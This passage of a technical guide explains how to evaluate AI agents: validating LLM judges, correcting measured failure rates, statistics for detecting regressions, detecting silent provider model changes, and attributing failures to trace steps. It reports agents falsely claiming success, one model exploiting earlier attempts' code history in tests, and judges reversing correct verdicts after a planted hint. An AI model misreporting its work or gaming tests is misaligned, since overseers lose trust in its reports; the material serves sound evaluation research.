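Both numbers are uncertain when the held-out set is small. If it contains 40 failing runs and the judge flags 36 of them, the measured sensitivity is 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.96. Even 40 failing runs are hard to find when the failure is rare, so teams often add examples from audits. Those examples may be more blatant than failures in real conversations. If they are, the judge's sensitivity will be lower in use than on the held-out set.

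A judge that did well elsewhere still needs this validation. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 judges, each a combination of a judging method and a model, on 931 runs by agents that operate phones. The researchers chose the judge that was most accurate on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth. With SPA-Bench left out, the chosen judge came within half a percentage point of the best judge on that benchmark. With AndroidWorld left out, it ranked ninth, with an accuracy of 90.6% against 95.1% for the best.

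### Judges contradicted by the system's state

False reports of success are hard for judges to detect because the evidence in the conversation is misleading. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five judge models on 295 customer-service runs for which the benchmark had checked the database. It measured them by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 with any of five prompts, or when given the full task specification.

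The judges gave too much weight to confident wording. They rated a run 0.27–0.36 points more "completed" when it contained phrases that assert completion, whatever had happened in the database. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. It had learned from labelled outcomes which phrases tend to accompany a false claim, so the shop would have to train its own classifier on labelled runs of its agent. All five judge models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

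The same study reports a best AUROC of only 0.54 on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps. This result is much weaker evidence against judges because the test set contained only failed runs, half with a false claim of success and half with an honest report of failure. A judge that correctly marked every run as incomplete, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5.

Judges also reject work that the agent completed. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* attributes such errors partly to judges that rely on the last screenshot and overlook evidence from earlier steps. Sometimes no screenshot shows the change, as when an agent deletes an item from a database.

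Other failures can be detected only by comparing messages. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test conversations, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The judge has to check the allergy against the items in the cart to assess the agent's reply. It classified this type of case as a brand voice issue. In one batch of tests, the automatic gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers had found, and in another it caught none of 23 confirmed defects. The test generator was designed to produce many conversations of this kind, so the gate would probably have caught a larger share of problems in ordinary traffic.

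One remedy is to let the judge inspect the system directly. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, gives them a summary of the agent's run and tools for inspecting the environment. The prompt states that the agent claims to have finished, and instructs the judge to check in the current state that the expected changes exist and are correct. A judge for the refund agent would need read-only access to the payment record. If the shop can state exactly which record should exist, a check written in code is cheaper and more reliable, but a judge with tools is useful when there are many acceptable outcomes.

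### Judges that follow a hint

Giving a judge model tools doesn't stop it from deferring to someone else's opinion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judge models access to the agent's full trace and the finished environment. They recorded each judge's verdict on a run, then repeated the evaluation with one added sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The sentence reversed up to 40% of a judge's originally correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one database migration, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had moved but still marked the run as failed because of the expert's supposed finding.

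Brown and colleagues compared the reasoning in each pair of runs. In 67–75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion, and then ruled against it. These two judges reversed more often when they investigated longer, though the correlation was weak and difficult cases might cause both. The two open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern. Telling a judge to investigate more thoroughly may therefore not help.

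Hints stating that an error was present had far more effect on judges than hints asking them to check for one, and an expert's opinion had more effect than an earlier LLM judge's. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful reversals, but they also made judges ignore hints that would have corrected a mistake.

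A shop could easily supply such hints by accident. If it uses a cheap judge to screen every conversation and a stronger one to review those flagged, it shouldn't give the second judge the first one's verdict. It should also ask a neutral question, such as "Does this message blame the customer?", rather than "Confirm that this message blames the customer."

Brown and colleagues also list biases that earlier studies found in judges without tools. These judges can favour an answer because of its position, length or style, or because it came from the same model as the judge (self-preference). A team that compares two answers can run the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and discard verdicts that change. Self-preference is a particular problem when the team compares models from different companies, because a judge may favour answers from models in its own family. The team should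 therefore measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model's outputs.

### A benchmark that made good answers look bad

Faulty oracles can also make a group of models look worse than they are. Shbita and colleagues tested four models on answering questions from supplied documents. A judge scored the answers, and the best model averaged only 0.74 out of 1 for correctness.

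The researchers noticed that several models had failed on the same part of the benchmark. The questions might have been hard, so they compared the judge's scores with subject experts' annotations and suspected the judge where the two differed. They also looked at results on similar benchmarks, since a model that does well on those but badly on this one probably has a problem specific to this benchmark.

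One question was how a company applies its methods for estimating unpaid medical costs. The reference answer was only that the method depends on the month. A complete answer would have described one method for the most recent two months and another for earlier months. One model's response left out the method for earlier months, as the human annotator noted, but the judge gave it full marks for correctness and completeness. A judge relying on this reference answer could not have detected the omission.

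Shbita and colleagues re-examined the reference answers, adjusted the judge to match the experts more closely, removed unreliable measures and added more judges. The same models then scored much higher:

| Model | Correctness before | Correctness after | Completeness before | Completeness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.2-8B | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
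| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

All four models gained 0.14 to 0.16 in correctness and kept their order. A team that only wanted the best model would have made the same choice under either evaluation. Under the old one, though, a team that required a correctness score of 0.80 would have rejected all four, or spent weeks fine-tuning a model when the fault was in the benchmark. The higher scores don't prove that the new evaluation is more accurate, because a more lenient judge would also raise them, and the judge in the medical example was too lenient. Measuring sensitivity and specificity on held-out expert labels would show whether the new evaluation is more accurate.

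### Correcting an observed rate

If the team knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the failure rate that the judge reports. Let p be the true share of failing runs and q the share that the judge flags. The flagged runs include real failures that the judge caught and acceptable runs that it flagged by mistake:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives

q = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp)

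and solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and was first used for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language-model judges. The formula works only if the judge does better than guessing, meaning that Se + Sp is greater than 1.

Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 8% of runs as blaming the customer. The corrected rate is

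p = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85 ≈ 3.5%

In 10,000 runs, the judge flags 800. About 353 runs really fail, and the judge catches 318 of them. The other 482 flags, about 60% of the total, are false. If the shop told its managers that 8% of customers get blamed, it would overstate the problem. An engineer who changes the prompt because of a few flagged runs may be trying to fix acceptable messages.

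When failures are rare, a small error in the specificity distorts the estimated failure rate more than an error in the sensitivity does. If the true specificity is 0.93, the same 8% implies a failure rate of 1.2%, and if it is 0.97, the rate is 5.7%. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 moves the estimate only from 3.5% to 4.0%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that the relative error grows with the false-positive rate divided by the true rate, so the same false-positive rate distorts the estimate more when the behaviour is rarer.

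### How far to trust the corrected rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate the uncertainty of the corrected rate. If the judge has assessed n runs, and people have labelled m₀ acceptable and m₁ failing runs to measure its errors, the variance is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

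With 10,000 judged runs, 200 labelled acceptable runs and 100 labelled failing ones, the shop's estimate of 3.5% has a 95% confidence interval from about 0% to 7%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's specificity, so labelling 2,000 acceptable runs instead of 200 narrows the interval to 2.3% to 4.8%. An approximate rule in Lee and colleagues' paper suggests labelling about eight acceptable runs for every failing one for this judge.

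The correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, J is 0.20, and dividing by it makes any error in the numerator five times as large.

The shop might do better to estimate the rate from a random sample labelled by people, without the judge. If people labelled 300 randomly chosen runs and found the same 3.5% rate, the interval would run from about 1.4% to 5.6%, which is narrower than the one the shop got from 300 labels and 10,000 judged runs. Lee and colleagues calculated that, even with unlimited judged runs, a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95 gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone only if the true rate lies between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges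 they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. For a rare failure, the shop may get more from using its judge to find suspicious runs for people to read.

The correction still works when the failure rate differs between labelled and real runs (40% and 3%, for example), provided that the judge catches the same share of failures and wrongly flags the same share of passing runs in both. Lee and colleagues found that several alternative estimators become biased in that situation.

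That condition is easy to break. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On labelled pairs, the judge had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94, and the researchers used these figures to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs in which humans had written both comments, so the researchers had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs, an assumption they call plausible but untested. The shop faces a similar risk when it changes models. The old agent may have written "you dropped it", while the new one hints that kettles rarely break in transit. A judge validated on the old agent's messages could miss more of the new agent's violations, and the correction would then make the new agent look better than it is.

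The formula doesn't help if the judge never flags anything. With q = 0 and a specificity of 0.95, it gives an impossible rate of −5.9%. This happened to Zhang and colleagues in the batch of 100 conversations where the gate reported no failures and reviewers confirmed 23 defects. To find out what such a judge is missing, someone has to read a random sample of the runs it passed.

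## Measuring how often a behaviour occurs and whether it has changed

Suppose the shop's agent makes a false refund claim in six of 300 test runs. If the team repeats the 300 runs without changing anything, it could easily get three false claims or ten. Before the team blames a new version for an increase, it needs to know how much the rate can vary by chance.

### Why identical requests get different replies

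A model usually picks each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the likeliest ones. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Lowering the temperature T moves probability towards the highest-scoring tokens. At T = 0 the server takes the top one, so the same text should always produce the same reply.

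A model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

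The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. Its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference determines which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice. The agent's answer about the kettle can therefore change with the number of other requests on the server.

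With kernels that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, these kernels took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt them, but users of a closed API can't choose their provider's kernels. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also found that the accuracy of one small reasoning model at temperature zero varied by up to 9%, depending on the number and type of GPUs and the batch size.

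The rest of the product varies too. The courier's website may time out, or an order may pass its return deadline between two runs. Earlier runs can also affect later ones. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the code history from previous attempts.

Even an agent that always gave the same response to the same message would have a failure rate, because customers send different messages. If it fails on 2% of those messages, its failure rate is 2%. Repeatability makes a failure easier to reproduce and study, but the team still has to test many different messages to measure the rate.

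### How many runs a rate needs

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as with samples of traces. A 95% chance of seeing a false refund claim at least once takes about 3,000 runs if the claim occurs in 0.1% of runs, and about 150 if it occurs in 2%.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate when a test finds nothing. The limit is the rate p at which n runs would all be clean 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, p is close to 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. At 20,000 refunds a month, that could still mean up to about 200 false claims a month.

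When there are some failures, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. If p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For six failures in 300 runs, the range is 0.9% to 4.3%. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works poorly for rare failures. With no failures, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, even though 300 runs without a failure don't prove that the agent never fails.

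*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses such intervals to give a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. If the shop tolerates false claims in at most 2% of runs, the system passes with zero failures in 300 runs, because the whole interval lies below 2%. The system fails with 20 failures, because the interval starts at 4.4%. Six failures are inconclusive because the interval includes 2%, so the team needs more runs.

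These ranges cover only chance variation between runs. If a judge counted the failures, the team also has to correct for the judge's errors.

### Succeeding every time

If an agent handles 95% of requests correctly and its failures are independent, the probability that it handles ten in a row correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Testers call the chance that all of k attempts succeed pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds pass@k. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents whose users expect consistent behaviour. For example, a programmer can try three generated patches and keep the one that works, but a customer who asks a shop's agent a question gets only one answer, so the first attempt has to be correct.

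Two agents with the same average failure rate can fail in very different ways. For example, one agent might fail 5% of the time on each of 20 kinds of request, while another always fails on one kind and never on the other 19. If the team repeats each test ten times, the first agent gets all ten right on about 60% of the tests and the second on 95%. If the next ten customers each bring one of the 20 kinds at random, either agent has about a 60% chance of serving all ten correctly. But the second agent will be much easier to repair, since its failures all come from one kind of request.

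### Comparing two versions

Small differences between versions take far more runs to detect than most teams expect. To distinguish rates p₁ and p₂ with a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 2% and 4%, this comes to 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 runs per version. With only 100 runs of each, the team would detect the doubling about one time in eight, so a result of "no significant difference" would be almost no evidence that the rate stayed the same.

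Larger changes take fewer runs to detect, but testing for them can still be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. For 50 scenarios and a complex agent that costs $5 to $15 per run, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The 100-run estimate is about right if the old rate is already known to be 90%. If the team has to measure both rates, it needs about 200 runs of each version per scenario.

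Running both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. Suppose the team tests 500 cases, and the old version fails 10 while the new one fails 20. If these were two separate samples, the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.06). But if both versions fail on the same eight cases, 14 cases remain where only one version fails: two for the old version and 12 for the new. If either version were equally likely to be the one that failed, McNemar's test shows that a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time, so the increase is probably real. Pairing helps because some cases are hard for both versions, and the test removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. If the two versions' failures were unrelated, pairing would not help.

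### Related prompts are not independent

The formulas so far assume independent runs. Suppose the team runs 20 scenarios 50 times each and gets 20 failures, all in the scenario where the order number contains a hyphen. The overall failure rate is 2%, and treating the 1,000 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. But the overall rate depends almost entirely on whether the team included a scenario with a hyphen. The failure rate is 40% in that scenario and 0% in the other 19, and the standard error calculated from those 20 rates is 2 percentage points.

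Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between scenarios. In this example ρ is about 0.39, so the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.39, or about 20. The 1,000 runs carry as much information about the overall rate as about 50 independent runs. Paraphrases of one message cause the same problem, and so do runs that all fail because the test server ran out of memory.

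The remedy is to calculate the uncertainty from the scenario averages, and to use the available runs for more scenarios instead of more repeats. Repeats are still useful for measuring how often the agent fails in a single scenario.

### Testing many properties

Each property the team tests adds another chance of a false alarm. With 40 independent properties and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, even if the new version is no different from the old one. Engineers could spend time on most releases investigating a regression that doesn't exist.

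The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of properties, so each would have to meet a threshold of 0.125% instead of 5%. Telling a 2% rate from a 4% rate would then take about 2,400 runs per version instead of 1,140. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The team sorts the 40 properties by p-value, smallest first, finds the last one whose p-value is no larger than its rank × 5% / 40, and flags that property and all those before it.

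A cheaper approach is to retest a property on fresh runs after its first alarm, and to conclude that it has changed only if the second test also raises an alarm. Of 40 unchanged properties, about two would raise an alarm on the first test, and on average only 0.1 would do so on both. For the few properties about money, the shop may reasonably skip the correction, since investigating a false alarm costs much less than releasing an agent that makes unapproved refunds.

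### Stopping a test early

Checking results as they come in and stopping as soon as a difference looks significant produces too many false alarms, because each check is another chance to mistake noise for a real difference. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, avoids this by setting the thresholds for stopping in advance.

Suppose the shop knows that its old version makes false claims in 2% of runs and wants to reject a new version if its rate is 4%. The shop keeps a running score for the new version. Each failure adds ln(0.04 / 0.02), or 0.69, and each clean run subtracts ln(0.98 / 0.96), or 0.021. If the shop allows a 5% risk of rejecting a good version and a 20% risk of accepting a bad one, it rejects the version when the score reaches ln(0.80 / 0.05) = 2.77 and accepts it when the score falls to ln(0.20 / 0.95) = −1.56. A version passes if its first 76 runs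 are clean, and each failure along the way means it needs about 34 more clean runs. The test takes about 210 runs on average if the true rate is 2% and 240 if it is 4%, while a test with a fixed number of runs needs about 390. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping early reduced the number of runs by 78%.

*AgentAssay* also proposes using more of each trace than its pass or fail result. It summarises the trace as a list of numbers describing features such as tool use and output structure, then tests whether those numbers have shifted. Bhardwaj reports that this detected 86% of behavioural changes in a setting where pass rates detected none. However, a person still has to decide whether a shift matters, because an agent can change its behaviour without breaking any rule, for example by starting to check the courier's records before it checks the order.

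### Betting on a change

Wald's test needs specific rates to compare, but the shop may not know what kind of change to expect. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a test that learns what to look for as it runs. It works like a gambler betting that two versions behave differently. If they don't, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so a large profit is evidence of a change.

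The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, both versions reply and a scoring function rates each reply from 0 to 1, giving b for the old version and b′ for the new one. The test then multiplies the wealth by

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε)

The function φ is a small neural network that sets the bets, and the test trains it only on earlier prompts. The tolerance ε is the amount of change the team is willing to ignore. The test reports a change when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% risk of a false alarm. That 5% is the risk over the whole test, no matter how often the team checks the results.

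For the refund agent, a simple fixed bet with ε = 0 could multiply the wealth by 1.5 when only the new version makes a false claim, multiply it by 0.5 when only the old one does, and leave it unchanged when they agree. If the versions are equally good, the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1. Eight disagreements in a row against the new version would raise the wealth from 1 to 25.6, which is above the threshold of 20 and would end the test. If only the new version failed in 3% of pairs and only the old one in 1%, reaching 20 would take roughly 570 pairs.

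Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models by fine-tuning and tested whether toxicity scores revealed the change. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time even for the altered versions closest to the original, with false alarms below 5%. In another experiment, it distinguished two models' translations in nearly every run after 100 samples. Toxicity and translation scores give some information on every reply, whereas a yes-or-no failure that occurs in 2% of runs gives information only when the versions disagree, so the shop will probably need more samples. The test also isn't designed to find isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never activate.

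*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the idea by letting the auditor use the results so far to choose which group of cases to sample next, while still controlling false alarms. The method can also allow for a change that begins partway through monitoring. Otherwise, a gambler who has lost small amounts for months on an unchanged agent needs a long time to recover once the agent changes.

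A team can also watch many properties by averaging the wealth of one gambler per property and keeping the threshold at 20. With 40 properties, if only one gambler's wealth grows after a change, it has to reach 800 to bring the average to 20. At a steady growth rate, this takes a little over twice as long as reaching 20. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) studies this kind of problem and points out that earlier work gave no explicit bounds on how long such combined tests take to raise an alarm.

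### Changes behind the provider's interface

The model the shop uses may change even if the shop changes nothing. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected them, and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. Running the whole test suite every hour to catch such changes would cost too much, so researchers have looked for much smaller tests that can detect them.

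One way to detect a change is to compare token probabilities over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes sending the single letter "x" and recording the log probabilities of the first token of the reply. These vary a little between identical requests, so the method averages several requests from each of two periods and compares the averages. It then shuffles the requests between the periods many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. The method detected a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

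The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability. Nobody outside the providers knows how many were real, and the two providers that replied to the researchers' questions declined to give details. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities.

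The 2026 method needs only the output text and uses the near-ties that make replies vary at temperature zero. The researchers send short random prompts three times each and keep those that produce different first tokens. A small change to the model usually breaks such a tie, so a prompt that used to produce different first tokens starts to produce only one. The researchers found suitable prompts on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how extensively they searched.

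A 23-day trial on 53 endpoints detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly monitoring would have cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

A gateway might also send only some requests to a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) simulated this with 30% of requests diverted and applied a betting test. The test needed about 28 queries on average to detect a different-sized model from the same family and about 68 to detect an unrelated model. It raised false alarms in 0.45% of cases where no requests were diverted, and it almost never detected a change in temperature alone.

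None of these alarms shows whether refunds are being handled worse. An alarm may go off because the provider installed a new GPU or switched to a model that handles refunds better. The shop can still use a cheap hourly check to decide when to run its expensive tests.

### Release gates and live monitoring

A release gate is a rule that blocks a new version until it passes certain checks. Anthropic distinguishes tests of what an agent can't yet do reliably, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which the agent should pass almost every time. Tasks become regression tests once the agent can do them reliably. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci* adds that every incident in production should become a regression test, written by the team that owned the incident.

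The shop could divide its checks like this:

| When | What runs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Every change to code, prompt or tools | Harness tests with fixed model responses, and 50 regression tasks with the real model | Broken code and large drops |
| Every night | 300 varied scenarios with the real model | Rates above about 1%, and smaller ones if the team pools several nights of the same version |
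| Before a new model or a major prompt change | A paired comparison of both versions on 1,000 or more cases | A doubling of a 2% failure rate |
| On live traffic | A code check of every refund message against the payment record, and a judge on a random sample | The actual rate among customers |
| Every hour | A few tokens from the provider's endpoint | A silent change of model or infrastructure |

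A suite of regression tests can fail often even when each test almost always passes. If each of 50 tasks passes 99.5% of the time, at least one will fail in 22% of runs of the suite. Huo and colleagues compare this to flaky tests in conventional software, which pass or fail without any change to the code. Rerunning a failed task until it passes can hide a real problem, because an agent that fails a task 30% of the time will pass at least once in three attempts 97% of the time. The team should instead run the failed task perhaps 20 times on each version and compare the failure rates.

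The gate should also require evidence that the new version hasn't made failures much more common. A rule that blocks a release only when the increase is statistically significant rewards teams for testing less, since small tests seldom find anything significant. The shop can instead require the upper end of the interval for the increase to stay below a limit, such as one percentage point. It should compare each version with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous release. Otherwise ten releases that each add half a point could raise the failure rate by five points without any of them failing the gate. A single unapproved refund over €100 should block the release, because the harness ought to make such refunds impossible.

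On live traffic, the rate of a behaviour can change because the customers or tools have changed. In the earlier prevalence example, the agent made false claims in about 0.3% of conversations, mostly after the refund tool returned an error. If the tool's error rate rises from 1% to 3%, the rate of false claims rises to 0.7%, although the agent behaves as before. Tracking conversations with and without a tool error separately would show the team that it should look at the refund tool first.

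## Finding the step at which an agent's run went wrong

When monitoring shows that the refund agent is making more false claims, someone has to work out where each failed run went wrong. This task, called failure attribution, means naming the agent and the step of the trace that caused the failure. Doing it by hand is slow. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs that took three annotators about 84 hours to label. Automated methods can do some of this work, but on long runs they still usually fail to find the right step.

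### What a trace must record

Suppose a customer asks about order 5512 and the agent refunds order 5521. If the trace contains only the agent's outputs, an engineer can't tell whether the model misread the number or the harness gave it the wrong order. The trace also has to contain the text the model received at each step.

Who&When mostly lacks those inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, went through its 184 cases and concluded that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them from the outputs alone. They built a benchmark called TraceElephant from 220 failed runs of three agent systems, with much fuller traces:

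| Level | What TraceElephant records |
|---|---|
| Whole run | The task, the system's design and code, and each agent's prompt and tools |
| Each step | Its number, the agent that acted, the complete input and the output |
| Each tool call | The tool's name, the arguments, the result and whether the call succeeded |

A small program between the agents and the model's API records every request and reply without changes to the agents' code. When Chen and colleagues had a GPT-4o judge search the full traces, it found the exact step where the run went wrong in 30% of runs. This fell to 19% when the traces left out the inputs, and to 17% when they also left out the information about the whole run.

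The shop should therefore store the exact context its harness sends to the model, including any shortened version of a long conversation. To rerun the agent from a step in the middle of a trace, it also needs a copy of the order and payment records as they stood at that step.

### Which step counts as the cause

Consider this run, in which the shop has added a second agent to check order numbers:

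1. The customer asks for a refund on order 5512.
2. The refund agent looks up order 5521.
3. The checking agent compares the numbers and approves the wrong one.
4. The refund agent pays the refund for order 5521.
5. The refund agent tells the customer that it has refunded order 5512.

Zhang and colleagues look for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with a correct action at step t, the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to follow from the correction. The decisive step is

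t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

For the refund run, t* is step 2, because the later steps would have gone well with the right order number. Only one agent acts at each step, so once we know the step, we also know the agent.

TraceElephant instead asks for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable:

t* = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }

Its annotators would choose step 3, because the wrong look-up could still be corrected at that point and catching it was the checking agent's job. A strict reading of the formula might even give step 4, since the refund agent could have noticed the mismatch before it paid. An engineer may want to fix both the decisive error, where the trouble began, and the safeguard that failed at the point of no return.

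The choice of definition changes which step is labelled in real runs. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) labels the first failure from which the run never recovers. One of its examples is a run of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web and read files. Who&When labels an early failure in this run, but the orchestrator recovered from it by switching to another agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. A method that gives the right answer under one definition can therefore score zero under the other.

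Listing every error avoids having to choose one, but it leaves the engineer with a lot to read. Barke and colleagues marked every failure in 44 runs of Magentic-One before they picked the critical step, and found 295, nearly seven per run.

Some runs have no decisive error in the strict sense. If the agent looks up the wrong order and also reads an outdated policy page, the customer may still get the wrong refund if only one mistake is corrected. For such runs, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. This requires a measure of partial failure, such as the amount of money misdirected.

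### Asking a judge to read the trace

The simplest method is to show a language model the failed trace and ask which agent made the mistake and at which step. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of this with GPT-4o. In the first, the model read the whole trace at once. In the second, it read the trace step by step and stopped at the first step it labelled a mistake. In the third, it decided which half of the trace contained the mistake, then repeated the process on that half until one step remained.

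Who&When has short runs of up to ten steps from automatically generated systems, and long runs from Magentic-One. These are the results when the judge did not know the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
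| Halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole trace helped GPT-4o identify the agent at fault, probably because it could compare all the agents' actions. It was poor at finding the exact step, and on the short runs a random guess did better than any of the three methods. On traces of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell almost to zero. If an answer within five steps of the label counts as correct, the whole-trace judge reached 43.1% on the long runs and the step-by-step judge 33.6%.

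The prompt was part of the problem. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, numbered the steps in the log and gave the judge a short version of the annotators' instructions. These changes raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the long runs from 6% to 24% in the setting where it was given the whole trace and the correct answer.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52.4% of short runs and 35.7% of long ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 46.0% and 39.3%. The test included only 28 long runs, of which GPT-5.6 Terra got 10 right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 11.

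Several judges can also vote. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentLocate, a system in which one judge proposes a step and several evaluators re-examine the trace. Each evaluator names a step and gives a confidence between 0 and 1, and the step with the highest total confidence wins. If two evaluators choose step 2 with confidences of 0.6 and 0.5, and one chooses step 4 with 0.9, step 2 wins by 1.1 to 0.9. The researchers found that neither the judge's first answer nor the vote was accurate enough to use as the final result, so they use the votes and the evaluators' explanations to fine-tune the judge, which then gives the final answer alone.

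### Checking constraints at each step

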